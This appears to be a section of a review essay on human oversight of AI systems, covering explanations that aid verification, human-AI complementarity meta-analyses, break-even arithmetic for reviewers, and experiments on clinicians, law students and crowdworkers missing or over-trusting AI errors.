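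In this model, trusting a program too much loses more time than it saves. A person who believes that the program is wrong 1% of the time, when the true figure is 10%, saves about 12 minutes on each draft but loses more than 30 minutes on average to missed errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer rather than with people. When the reviewer was given an error rate ten times too low, it checked far fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. It also tended to check either everything or nothing, instead of adjusting gradually as the model predicts.

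### Explanations that make checking cheaper

If checking an answer takes too much effort, a designer can try to make it easier by having the machine explain the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In its main example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or trust the program. If the program draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through, but it shows that the person needs to look further.

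If the question becomes which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit no longer helps much, for the same reason that the driver's route doesn't show that no other route is shorter. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits would help. It probably would, though the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit.

Many explanations describe how the machine reached its answer but do not show that the answer is right. Fok and Weld imagine a program that judges a film review to be positive and highlights the phrases that influenced its judgment, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights are accurate, but the judgment is wrong because the review goes on to call the film terrible. By contrast, a highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm where he was born, if the reader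 trusts the source.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. In their judgement, the machine's explanations allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and machine together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such benefit, and three showed one that might have come from the machine's answers and confidence scores rather than the explanations. These results support their theory but are not an independent test of it, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. For instance, they judged that the explanations allowed verification in one task involving questions about long texts but not in another.

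Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how hard it was to check an AI's answers directly. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The researchers measured how often people accepted its wrong answers.

In the largest mazes (50 × 50), people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI also highlighted its path. The highlighting made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. The researchers had expected this for the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but had predicted a benefit for the medium ones. Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation, presumably because the words were so laborious to follow through the maze. People also accepted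 fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, as would be expected if they weigh the effort of checking against the reward.

In one version, the path turned blue after it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. But every wrong path in these studies went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would find the mistake. Outside a maze, an explanation can be wrong even when every step looks right.

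### Default judgments and the documents behind them

A default judgment is a court's ruling against a defendant who has not responded to the case. In Los Angeles, a court attorney has about four minutes to check each debt buyer's request for one against more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that recommends whether the case meets each requirement, quotes the evidence, and links to the page it came from.

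The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The assisted group was right on about 94% of requirements and the unassisted group on about 88%, a relative gain of 6.0%, and the assisted group was 25.9% faster. The statistically significant gains in accuracy were on requirements that involved searching the file for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. A person can confirm a date in seconds once the assistant has found the page.

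The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they still made six errors per hundred decisions, compared with about seven for the assistant alone. They must therefore have gone wrong on at least two or three decisions per hundred that the assistant got right.

Access to the case files may well explain why the students caught so many of the assistant's errors, but it can't explain the difference between the groups, since both had the files. On the requirements that the assistant got wrong, the unassisted students, who had only the files and a checklist, were right slightly more often than the assisted ones. So the students seem to have been able to find the right answer from the files, and the assistant's advice sometimes led them away from it.

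*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 162 members of the public judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles. Of these answers, 30% were wrong. Going by the published averages, people who could open the full article caught roughly 74% of the wrong answers, those who saw its three most relevant paragraphs caught 81%, and those who saw only an AI's explanation of the answer caught 40%. This was a harsh test of explanations, because they were meant to justify the answer whether or not it was right. Still, people who saw even a small part of the source did much better than people who saw only an explanation.

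But having the documents isn't enough. The Los Angeles court had them too, and it rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, although the researchers found six with defects serious enough to require rejection. The students had more time and a checklist, and they were also much more willing to reject cases, including valid ones. To measure how much the files helped, researchers would need another group of students who got the assistant's recommendations but couldn't open the files.

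## When does the team do better than either member alone?

The law students who reviewed default judgments with an assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone and much better than the students without it. When a person and a machine together do better than either does alone, the result is called complementarity. This is a stricter test than whether the machine helps the person. If a doctor's score rises from 80% to 90% with a program's help, but the program alone scores 95%, the program has helped the doctor, but the two together do worse than the program alone.

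### The break-even point

Take a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. The machine answers first. The person then adopts its answer or overrides it, which here can only mean switching to the other one. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, *r* the share of its wrong outputs that the person fixes, and *w* the share of its right outputs that the person spoils. The team ends up right if the machine was right and the person left the answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and the person switched it:

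team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting *a* leaves the difference that the person makes, (1 − *a*)*r* − *aw*. So the team beats the machine only if

(1 − *a*)*r* > *aw*

or, in words, if the person fixes more errors than they introduce.

A reviewer who catches most of a machine's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer fixes 60% of its errors but spoils 5% of its right answers. Over 1,000 cases, the reviewer will on average fix 30 of the machine's 50 errors and spoil 47.5 of its 950 right answers. The team is then right 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 93.25% of the time, compared with 95% for the machine alone.

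Rearranged, the condition is *r* ÷ *w* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). At 95% accuracy the right-hand side is 19, so whatever makes the reviewer doubt an output has to turn up more than 19 times as often with wrong outputs as with right ones. This reviewer manages 12 times. The requirement gets steeper as the machine improves:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors fixed if *r* = 60% | Right answers the reviewer can spoil before the team falls behind |
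|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 15% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

The table probably overstates the reviewer's performance, because it holds *r* at 60% throughout. If better machines mostly stop making the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot. The reviewer may also share them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

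Another way to put the condition is that more than half of the outputs the person overrides must be wrong. (For the radiologist in the earlier example the figure was one in five. She wasn't forced to switch when she doubted an output: she looked again, and could come back to the machine's answer.)

The condition does not include the person's own accuracy. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone can still improve a machine that is right 95% of the time, if they override it selectively. Overriding it whenever they disagree would bring the team down to 80%. But if they override only when they are almost certain, they might fix a fifth of the machine's errors and spoil one in 200 of its right answers. Per 1,000 cases, that is 10 errors fixed and about 5 introduced, so the team scores 95.5%. This reviewer is more useful than the one who caught 60% of the errors, despite catching only a third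 as many.

Where the person is the stronger of the two, beating the machine isn't enough, and the team has to beat the person as well.

### How often do teams manage it?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the experiments gave 370 comparisons in total. To put different tasks on one scale, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

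The teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two members (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So the AI usually helped the people, but on average it would have been better still to use the stronger member alone.

Results varied widely around the average, and the largest difference depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team did better than both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Results also varied by type of task. Teams did worse than their better member alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and did not differ significantly from zero.

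One study in the collection ran several tasks with the same interface and participant pool, and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was lower than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which was higher than either alone.

The break-even formula implies that people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds to get from 73% to 90%, even if they changed none of its correct answers. On the reviews, the team's 69% is what one would expect if people had overridden about 9% of the AI's answers at random. They were close to guessing, with 55% accuracy on a two-way choice, so their doubts about an answer were hardly related to whether it was wrong.

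Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. That is plausible, but the comparison is across different experiments, so it can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of the task. The tasks people do well may often be the ones where they can check the machine's answer. For example, someone who doubts the machine's answer about a bird in a photograph can look again, but a fake review contains nothing comparable to look at.

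Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation did not significantly affect whether the team beat its better member. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was 0.22, but three experiments are far too few to rely on.

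The negative average may slightly understate how well teams do. Experimenters identify the better member after seeing the scores, so when the two are close, luck inflates the score the team has to beat. The average also depends on which years are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23.

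### Have language models changed the picture?

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the researchers who ran them hoped that generative models would do better, especially on creative work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). They again did worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

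The new result counts against the idea that the old one arose only because early systems were clumsy. It isn't good evidence that things have got worse since 2024, because the two intervals overlap a good deal and leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the new figure to −0.20.

Only 171 of the 1,955 new comparisons could test for complementarity, because most researchers never measured how the AI performed alone. Much medical research also lacks this measurement. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, a meta-analysis that Feuerriegel co-wrote, combines 15 studies of 498 physicians and reports that those who had help from a language model made better diagnoses than those who did not (*g* = 0.20). This result doesn't show whether physicians with the model did better than the model alone.

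In the 2026 results, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task more often beat their better member, or came closer to doing so, than teams without such a division. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because they compared many features of the studies without correcting for the number of comparisons, and those features tend to occur together.

AI agents searched for the papers, judged which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked a further 30 and found no wrong figures in the extracted data. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with errors in nearly one paper in ten, and the researchers acknowledge that models from different companies may make similar mistakes. The overall pattern would probably hold despite a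 fair number of such errors, because people found the same pattern by hand in 2024.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that, in the typical study, a participant came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. It is hard to see how anyone could learn when to override a machine under those conditions.

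Ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. When people got both feedback and explanations, teams tended to beat their better member (*g* = 0.30), but this figure comes from 24 comparisons and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. When people got explanations without feedback, teams did clearly worse than their better member (−0.31). None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

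If they are right, the 2024 average understates what practised teams can do. How much practice helps at work depends on whether people get feedback. A driver learns the true arrival time every day, but an estimator who doesn't check a quote may never find out it was wrong.

### 1,586 questions and a gain of four

In most of these experiments a person looked at every case. An alternative is to use the person's answer only where the machine is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on 1,586 questions. Some asked for facts or specialist knowledge, some were about long texts, and some asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

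The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025. It answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and the researchers used its most common answer. About 420 members of the public answered the same questions, with at least three people answering each one. The researchers used 40% of the questions to set the rules for choosing between the AI's answer and the human answer, then tested the rules on the remaining 952. On those 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time.

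The simplest rule used the human answer whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Others also took account of how confident the people were. The best of them scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to show that a gain of this size was real. (The researchers put its chance of detecting one at 5.4%.)

There was more to gain than that. On 8.9% of the questions the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect rule would have reached roughly 78%. The trouble was finding those questions. The AI's confidence was only a moderate guide to where it had gone wrong, and on the questions about suspicious behaviour it was no better than a coin toss. The rules ended up using the AI's answer for between 93% and 99% of all questions. (How to decide which cases go to a person comes up again in the section on safeguards.)

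Xu and colleagues then gave people help on the questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, taking the bottom 10% in most categories and the bottom 20% in one. This came to 191 questions, 122 of them in the test set. New participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering.

| 122 low-confidence questions | People without this help | People with it | AI alone |
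|---|---|---|---|
| Average of individual answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 35.2% | 38.5% | 37.7% |

By majority vote, people with help got 47 questions right, only one more than the AI's 46. Individual answers improved by almost ten points, but that mostly brought people up to the AI's level.

This improvement was larger on questions that the AI got right, where its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points. On questions that it got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The AI got 38% of the questions right, and these accounted for about two-thirds of the overall improvement. People were mostly adopting the AI's good answers, which can raise their accuracy to the AI's level but not above it.

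The researchers read this as over-reliance, but the figures support a milder version of that. On average, people did no worse on the questions where the AI was wrong, and may have done slightly better, but they didn't use the help to catch its mistakes. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second even when it was correct, and on tedious questions some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

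In another version, the AI broke each question into parts, about nine on average, and people answered the parts on which it was least confident. This helped with questions that divide naturally, such as those that require looking up several facts. But on the transcripts, the majority answer with this help was wrong for all 17 in the test set, while people without it got nine right. The AI had divided up whatever the conversation was about (gardening, in one case), and nobody was asked whether the assistant was acting suspiciously.

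The participants weren't experts, and experts might catch more. But models stronger than GPT-5-mini are now common, and a stronger model is harder for a person to improve on. The comparison with "people alone" is also inexact, because participants could search the internet and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them entirely.

Complementarity is still possible. The law students achieved a little of it, as did the people who looked at birds, and teams also gained in a trivia tournament described in a later section. The law students and the people who looked at birds had something in front of them to check the answer against.

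### Is accuracy the right yardstick?

If the law requires a doctor to decide, a hospital can't choose to use a program alone. The useful comparison is then between a doctor with the program and one without it, as Vaccaro and her co-authors accepted in 2024. People also want more than accuracy. A team that is only as accurate as its better member may still be faster or cheaper, and it includes someone who can answer for the result.

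*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) collects objections of this kind. Complementarity only compares the team with its members, so two very inaccurate members can achieve it by being slightly less inaccurate together. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of patients. The measure doesn't account for how large the gain is or what it took to achieve. People can calculate it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to override the output on the screen.

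They reply that the measure should be kept, but only as one piece of evidence among several that a process is reliable. They start from reliabilism, the view in philosophy that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. A patient who hears a diagnosis from a doctor working with an AI system can't check it, but can reasonably ask whether that way of reaching diagnoses is reliable. Evidence that it is includes a record of the team beating both the doctor and the system alone, testing under realistic conditions, training, monitoring and a clear line of responsibility.

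On this view, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A person who always defers to a machine that never errs is using a perfectly reliable process, even though the two together cannot do better than the machine alone. Ferrario and colleagues also imagine a forensic examiner who compares voices on recordings with the help of a validated program. The two nearly always agree. Further deliberation between them would make the results slightly more accurate, but the examiner would have to document every step to a standard that survives cross-examination. Cases would pile up as a result, so the laboratory does better to accept the small loss of accuracy.

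To make that trade-off explicit, they propose subtracting the cost of teamwork from its benefit:

net gain = reduction in errors − *λ* × cost

*λ* (lambda) is the smallest improvement that the institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose that, over 100 cases, working together prevents one more error than the better member would alone, but takes 200 extra minutes. A laboratory willing to use up to 300 minutes to prevent an error sets *λ* at 1/300, so its net gain is 1 − 200/300, or a third of an error. A laboratory willing to use only 100 minutes sets *λ* at 1/100 and gets 1 − 200/100, a net loss of one error. The calculation is much the same as the one for deciding whether a check is worthwhile, and the hard part is still agreeing on how much preventing an error is worth.

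The reply seems right about what complementarity can prove, but the team still needs to be compared with its better member, because otherwise nobody knows how much accuracy is lost in pursuing other goals. The reviewer who lowered accuracy from 95% to 93.25% fixed 30 errors per 1,000 cases and introduced 47.5. If each error fixed would have done more than about 1.6 times as much harm as each error introduced, the reviewer is worth having despite the lower accuracy. That could easily be so if the fixed errors are missed cancers and the new ones are unnecessary second scans. If the two kinds are equally harmful and the reviewer is there only so that someone is accountable, then accountability adds 17.5 errors per 1,000 cases. An institution might accept those extra errors, but it can't weigh them unless it has measured how accurate the machine is alone.

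## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Reviewers can fix only the errors they notice or at least suspect. To measure how many they catch, researchers often decide in advance when a machine will be wrong, then count how often people go along with it. People usually miss a large share of these errors. The share varies by task, and its significance depends on which group the researchers use for comparison.

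### A heart-sound program that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, all German-speaking. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI system's answer to help. The researchers said the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

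Each block contained five normal and five abnormal heart recordings. In the third block, the system labelled three of each as abnormal, so its labels gave no information about the heart. In the last block, every label was wrong, so anyone who noticed could have got a perfect score by reversing them.

Participants' average accuracy was 81% in the first block, when the system was 90% accurate, and 58% in the last, when the system was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake in the last block meant accepting the system's wrong answer, which participants did about 42% of the time. In the first block, they were less accurate than the system, so they also rejected some of its right answers.

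Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the system's answer, and could then change their minds. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, and the researchers expected it to help. The accuracy of the unaided first judgements, which also serve as a baseline, did not change significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings were not getting harder. From the second block on, people with the system's help did worse than this baseline.

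The group that judged first did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the system's answer first. In that block, anyone who changed an answer to match the system replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It is less clear that judging first did harm, because the 12.5-point gap could be chance. Individual scores varied widely, and with 24 people in each group, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors.

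Afterwards, six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did, ten from the group that saw the system's answer first and eight from the group that judged first. Even 18 may overstate how many noticed, because some people will answer yes to such a question whether or not anything has changed, and the experiment had no comparison group whose system stayed reliable.

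Participants' trust in the system fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. People in the group that judged first also became less confident in their unaided judgements, although those judgements were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

That would have been a sensible reaction if the 96% had still been true, so the participants' mistake was to go on believing that figure. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, the system is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent. The doctor is wrong and the system right in 0.25 × 0.96 = 24% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.75 × 0.04 = 3%. So when they disagree, the doctor is wrong eight times out of nine.

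In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as it might in a serious malfunction. This extra clue makes the result for that block harder to interpret, because the mismatch may have confused people as well as warned them.

### Wrong advice on patients

Before the heart-sound trial, the best-known experiment of this kind was on mammograms. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

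Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians who had taken 20 hours of AI training. The course covered how language models work and how to spot their errors, according to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. One randomly chosen half got suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the difference there was about 28 points.

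Neither experiment shows how much harm the wrong advice did. In the three altered cases of the 2025 trial, the comparison group had the right answer on the screen, so part of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping that group rather than bad advice hurting the other. Even someone who ignored every suggestion would have done worse than the comparison group. Measuring the harm requires a group that works without advice.

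Morey, Rayo and Woods report an experiment in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025) and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). About 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with the AI's prediction of the risk of an emergency, with its notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

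Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages seem to refer to the gap between people's ratings of emergencies and non-emergencies, which would explain how a fall can exceed 100%. Suppose that, without AI, the average rating is 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8. A fall of 100% closes it, and a fall of 120% reverses it, so that patients in no danger are rated slightly higher than those in danger.

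Participants handled some of these cases easily without AI and got them wrong with it, so this experiment shows that the advice itself caused harm. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. The predictions could still help on average. If each one helped as much as in the best case or hurt as much as in the worst, average performance would improve as long as fewer than about one in three was misleading. But the researchers object to judging by averages, because frequent small gains can hide a rare disaster. They are promoting their own testing method, which measures how teams cope when the machine does badly, but their objection is sound, because slightly better ratings for ten patients don't make up for dismissing one emergency.

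An earlier diagnosis experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also tested clinicians without AI, who were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy fell to 61.7% when the AI's predictions were systematically biased. Accuracy was 63.9% when the biased predictions came with explanations, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

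In many of these experiments, people never learned which outputs were wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, told participants after every case whether the recommendation was right. The 68 participants, of whom 59 said they were nurses and nine said they were physicians, each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. They gained points for accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost points otherwise. Although the feedback soon showed that the machine was wrong about half the time, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680).

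Participants could tell wrong recommendations from right ones to some extent. They were three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, and they trusted the wrong ones about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale. That ability is very useful with a machine that is right only half the time, though it would be far too weak for one that is right 95% of the time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) likewise report that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

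### Evaluators who expected errors

The heart-sound participants believed they were using an excellent system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues told people that the machine was right most of the time but not always. They chose questions so that exactly 75% of a language model's own answers were right, rather than planting errors.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people from an online panel each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always adopting its answer.

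Each participant had one question on which the model's original answer was wrong, giving 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 cases. The researchers read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had supported the right answer this time. Another 12 were explained by things like slips and lucky guesses. In the other 40, people had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies, so participants caught about one error in five themselves.

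The overall accuracy implies that people ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions that the model got right. They disagreed with the model roughly twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With a machine that is 75% accurate, they would have to disagree three times as often to break even.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference overall, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. The researchers found that benefit in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

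In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose people more carefully and gave them more time. They paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Participants first saw the model's answer and reasoning. Half also got a model-generated list of points to investigate, meant to help them check the answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, again about the same as the model.

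Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answer. They averaged 73%, so the online sources were good enough for people to roughly match the model's 75% without its help. Yet people who had both the sources and the model's answer did no better. The ten people's scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answer. Those 106 people's scores were bunched much more tightly around 75%, as one would expect if most of them usually agreed with the model.

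The research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened with later recruits, who could earn another $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues think that participants grew more confident whenever they confirmed any of the answer's claims, including those irrelevant to which option was right. One question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better, and the two differed in a single word. Someone who looked up the word for "funeral" would find that the model had translated it properly, but both options contained that word.

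Of all the questions in these experiments, these come closest to retrieval, because a Lojban dictionary or a legal textbook contains much of what a person needs to answer them. The model, however, produced its answers by inference. The clinical experiments all tested diagnostic advice, which people often cannot look up. The table shows how often people also answered wrongly after a wrong output.

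| Experiment | Kind of output | Outputs that were wrong | People also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Diagnostic advice | 100% | 42% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Diagnostic advice | 30%, after ten right ones | About 54% to 80%, depending on experience |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Diagnostic advice | 52% | 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Close to retrieval | 25% | 62.5% |

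The percentages in the last column include mistakes that people would have made anyway, so they overstate the machine's influence. No machine in the table did a plain calculation, such as an insulin dose. Calculations are different in two ways that could matter here. A person with some practice can catch a wildly wrong dose by a gross-error check, which has no equivalent for a heart murmur. On the other hand, a wrong number that falls within the plausible range comes with no reasoning in which to find a contradiction. (Machines at work are also usually wrong far less often than these, which may make their errors harder to notice.)

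### Why wrong answers get through

One likely reason is that people try less hard when they have a good machine. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this by asking 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of job applicants from 44 CVs. Recruiters with a better AI spent less time and effort on each CV, followed its choice more automatically and were less accurate than recruiters with a worse one.

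People can reasonably put less effort into checking when errors become rare, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters cut back too far, since their finished work got worse. Laziness can't be the whole explanation for missed errors, though. The freelancers spent far longer on each question than most jobs would allow, and according to AI Frontiers, the nursing results did not come from lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

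People also tend to stop looking once the machine agrees with them. If there are two possible answers, and a doctor who is right 75% of the time makes errors independently of the machine, the doctor will make the same mistake in a quarter of the cases where the machine is wrong. In those cases no disagreement prompts a second look, and the doctor will probably feel more certain than before. Judging before seeing the machine's answer can't help here, because the machine's wrong answer confirms the doctor's own. Recchia and colleagues mention a pathology experiment by Rosbach and others in which specialists working with AI also showed confirmation bias. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' own study showed a related effect, but the belief they set out to confirm came from the machine.

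In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether 577 American adults would lose faith in a machine that failed at something easy. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

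People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Two earlier studies had found that people think a model less accurate after it fails on an easy task. Participants in this study also lowered their general expectations of AI more after easy failures, but this hardly affected their bids.

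The bids measure willingness to use a tool, and the researchers pointed out every failure, so the experiment doesn't test whether people notice errors. It does suggest that people adjust too little once they know about them. A tool that works nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try here, and one that works five times in ten is worth 25 cents. The value falls by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, which could explain some of this.)

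Difficulty did not have the expected effect in the clinical experiments either. The nursing participants made mistakes with AI on cases they found easy without it, so being able to do a task well does not guarantee that someone will resist bad advice on it. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, people trusted the AI less on cases that seemed hard to diagnose, whereas they should have trusted it more if people defer to machines mainly when they feel a task is beyond them.

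The last explanation is that people often have nothing to tell them that the machine has gone wrong. The participants in the heart-sound trial could at least compare the system's answers with what they heard. How much would that have told them? Take the doctor who is right 75% of the time again, with errors independent of the system's. The expected number of agreements in each block of ten is:

| Accuracy of the system | Agreements expected in ten cases |
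|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 60% | 5.5 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 2.5 |

A fall from seven agreements to five is weak evidence that the system has become less accurate. Even if it were still 90% accurate, about one doctor in seven would agree with it five times or fewer in a given block. Most of the decline was therefore nearly invisible to any one doctor, and it is unfair to blame them for missing it. The collapse in the last block was visible because the system contradicted most of what they heard.

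With more cases, the decline would have been obvious much sooner. Over 1,000 patients, agreement would fall from 700 cases to 550 when the system's accuracy dropped to 60%, a drop far larger than chance could explain. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients, are better able than an individual doctor to detect a malfunction.

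Lack of evidence is a weaker explanation for the freelancers' results, because they had the internet and 20 minutes. The ten who worked without the model's answer showed that freelancers could find relevant evidence, but those who had seen the answer made poor use of the evidence.

### People who rely too little

A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists found that they relied little on AI. This protects patients from the AI's errors, but it also deprives them of its correct answers unless the dermatologists can tell which answers are correct.

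*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access were not adopting most of the answers that would have improved their scores.

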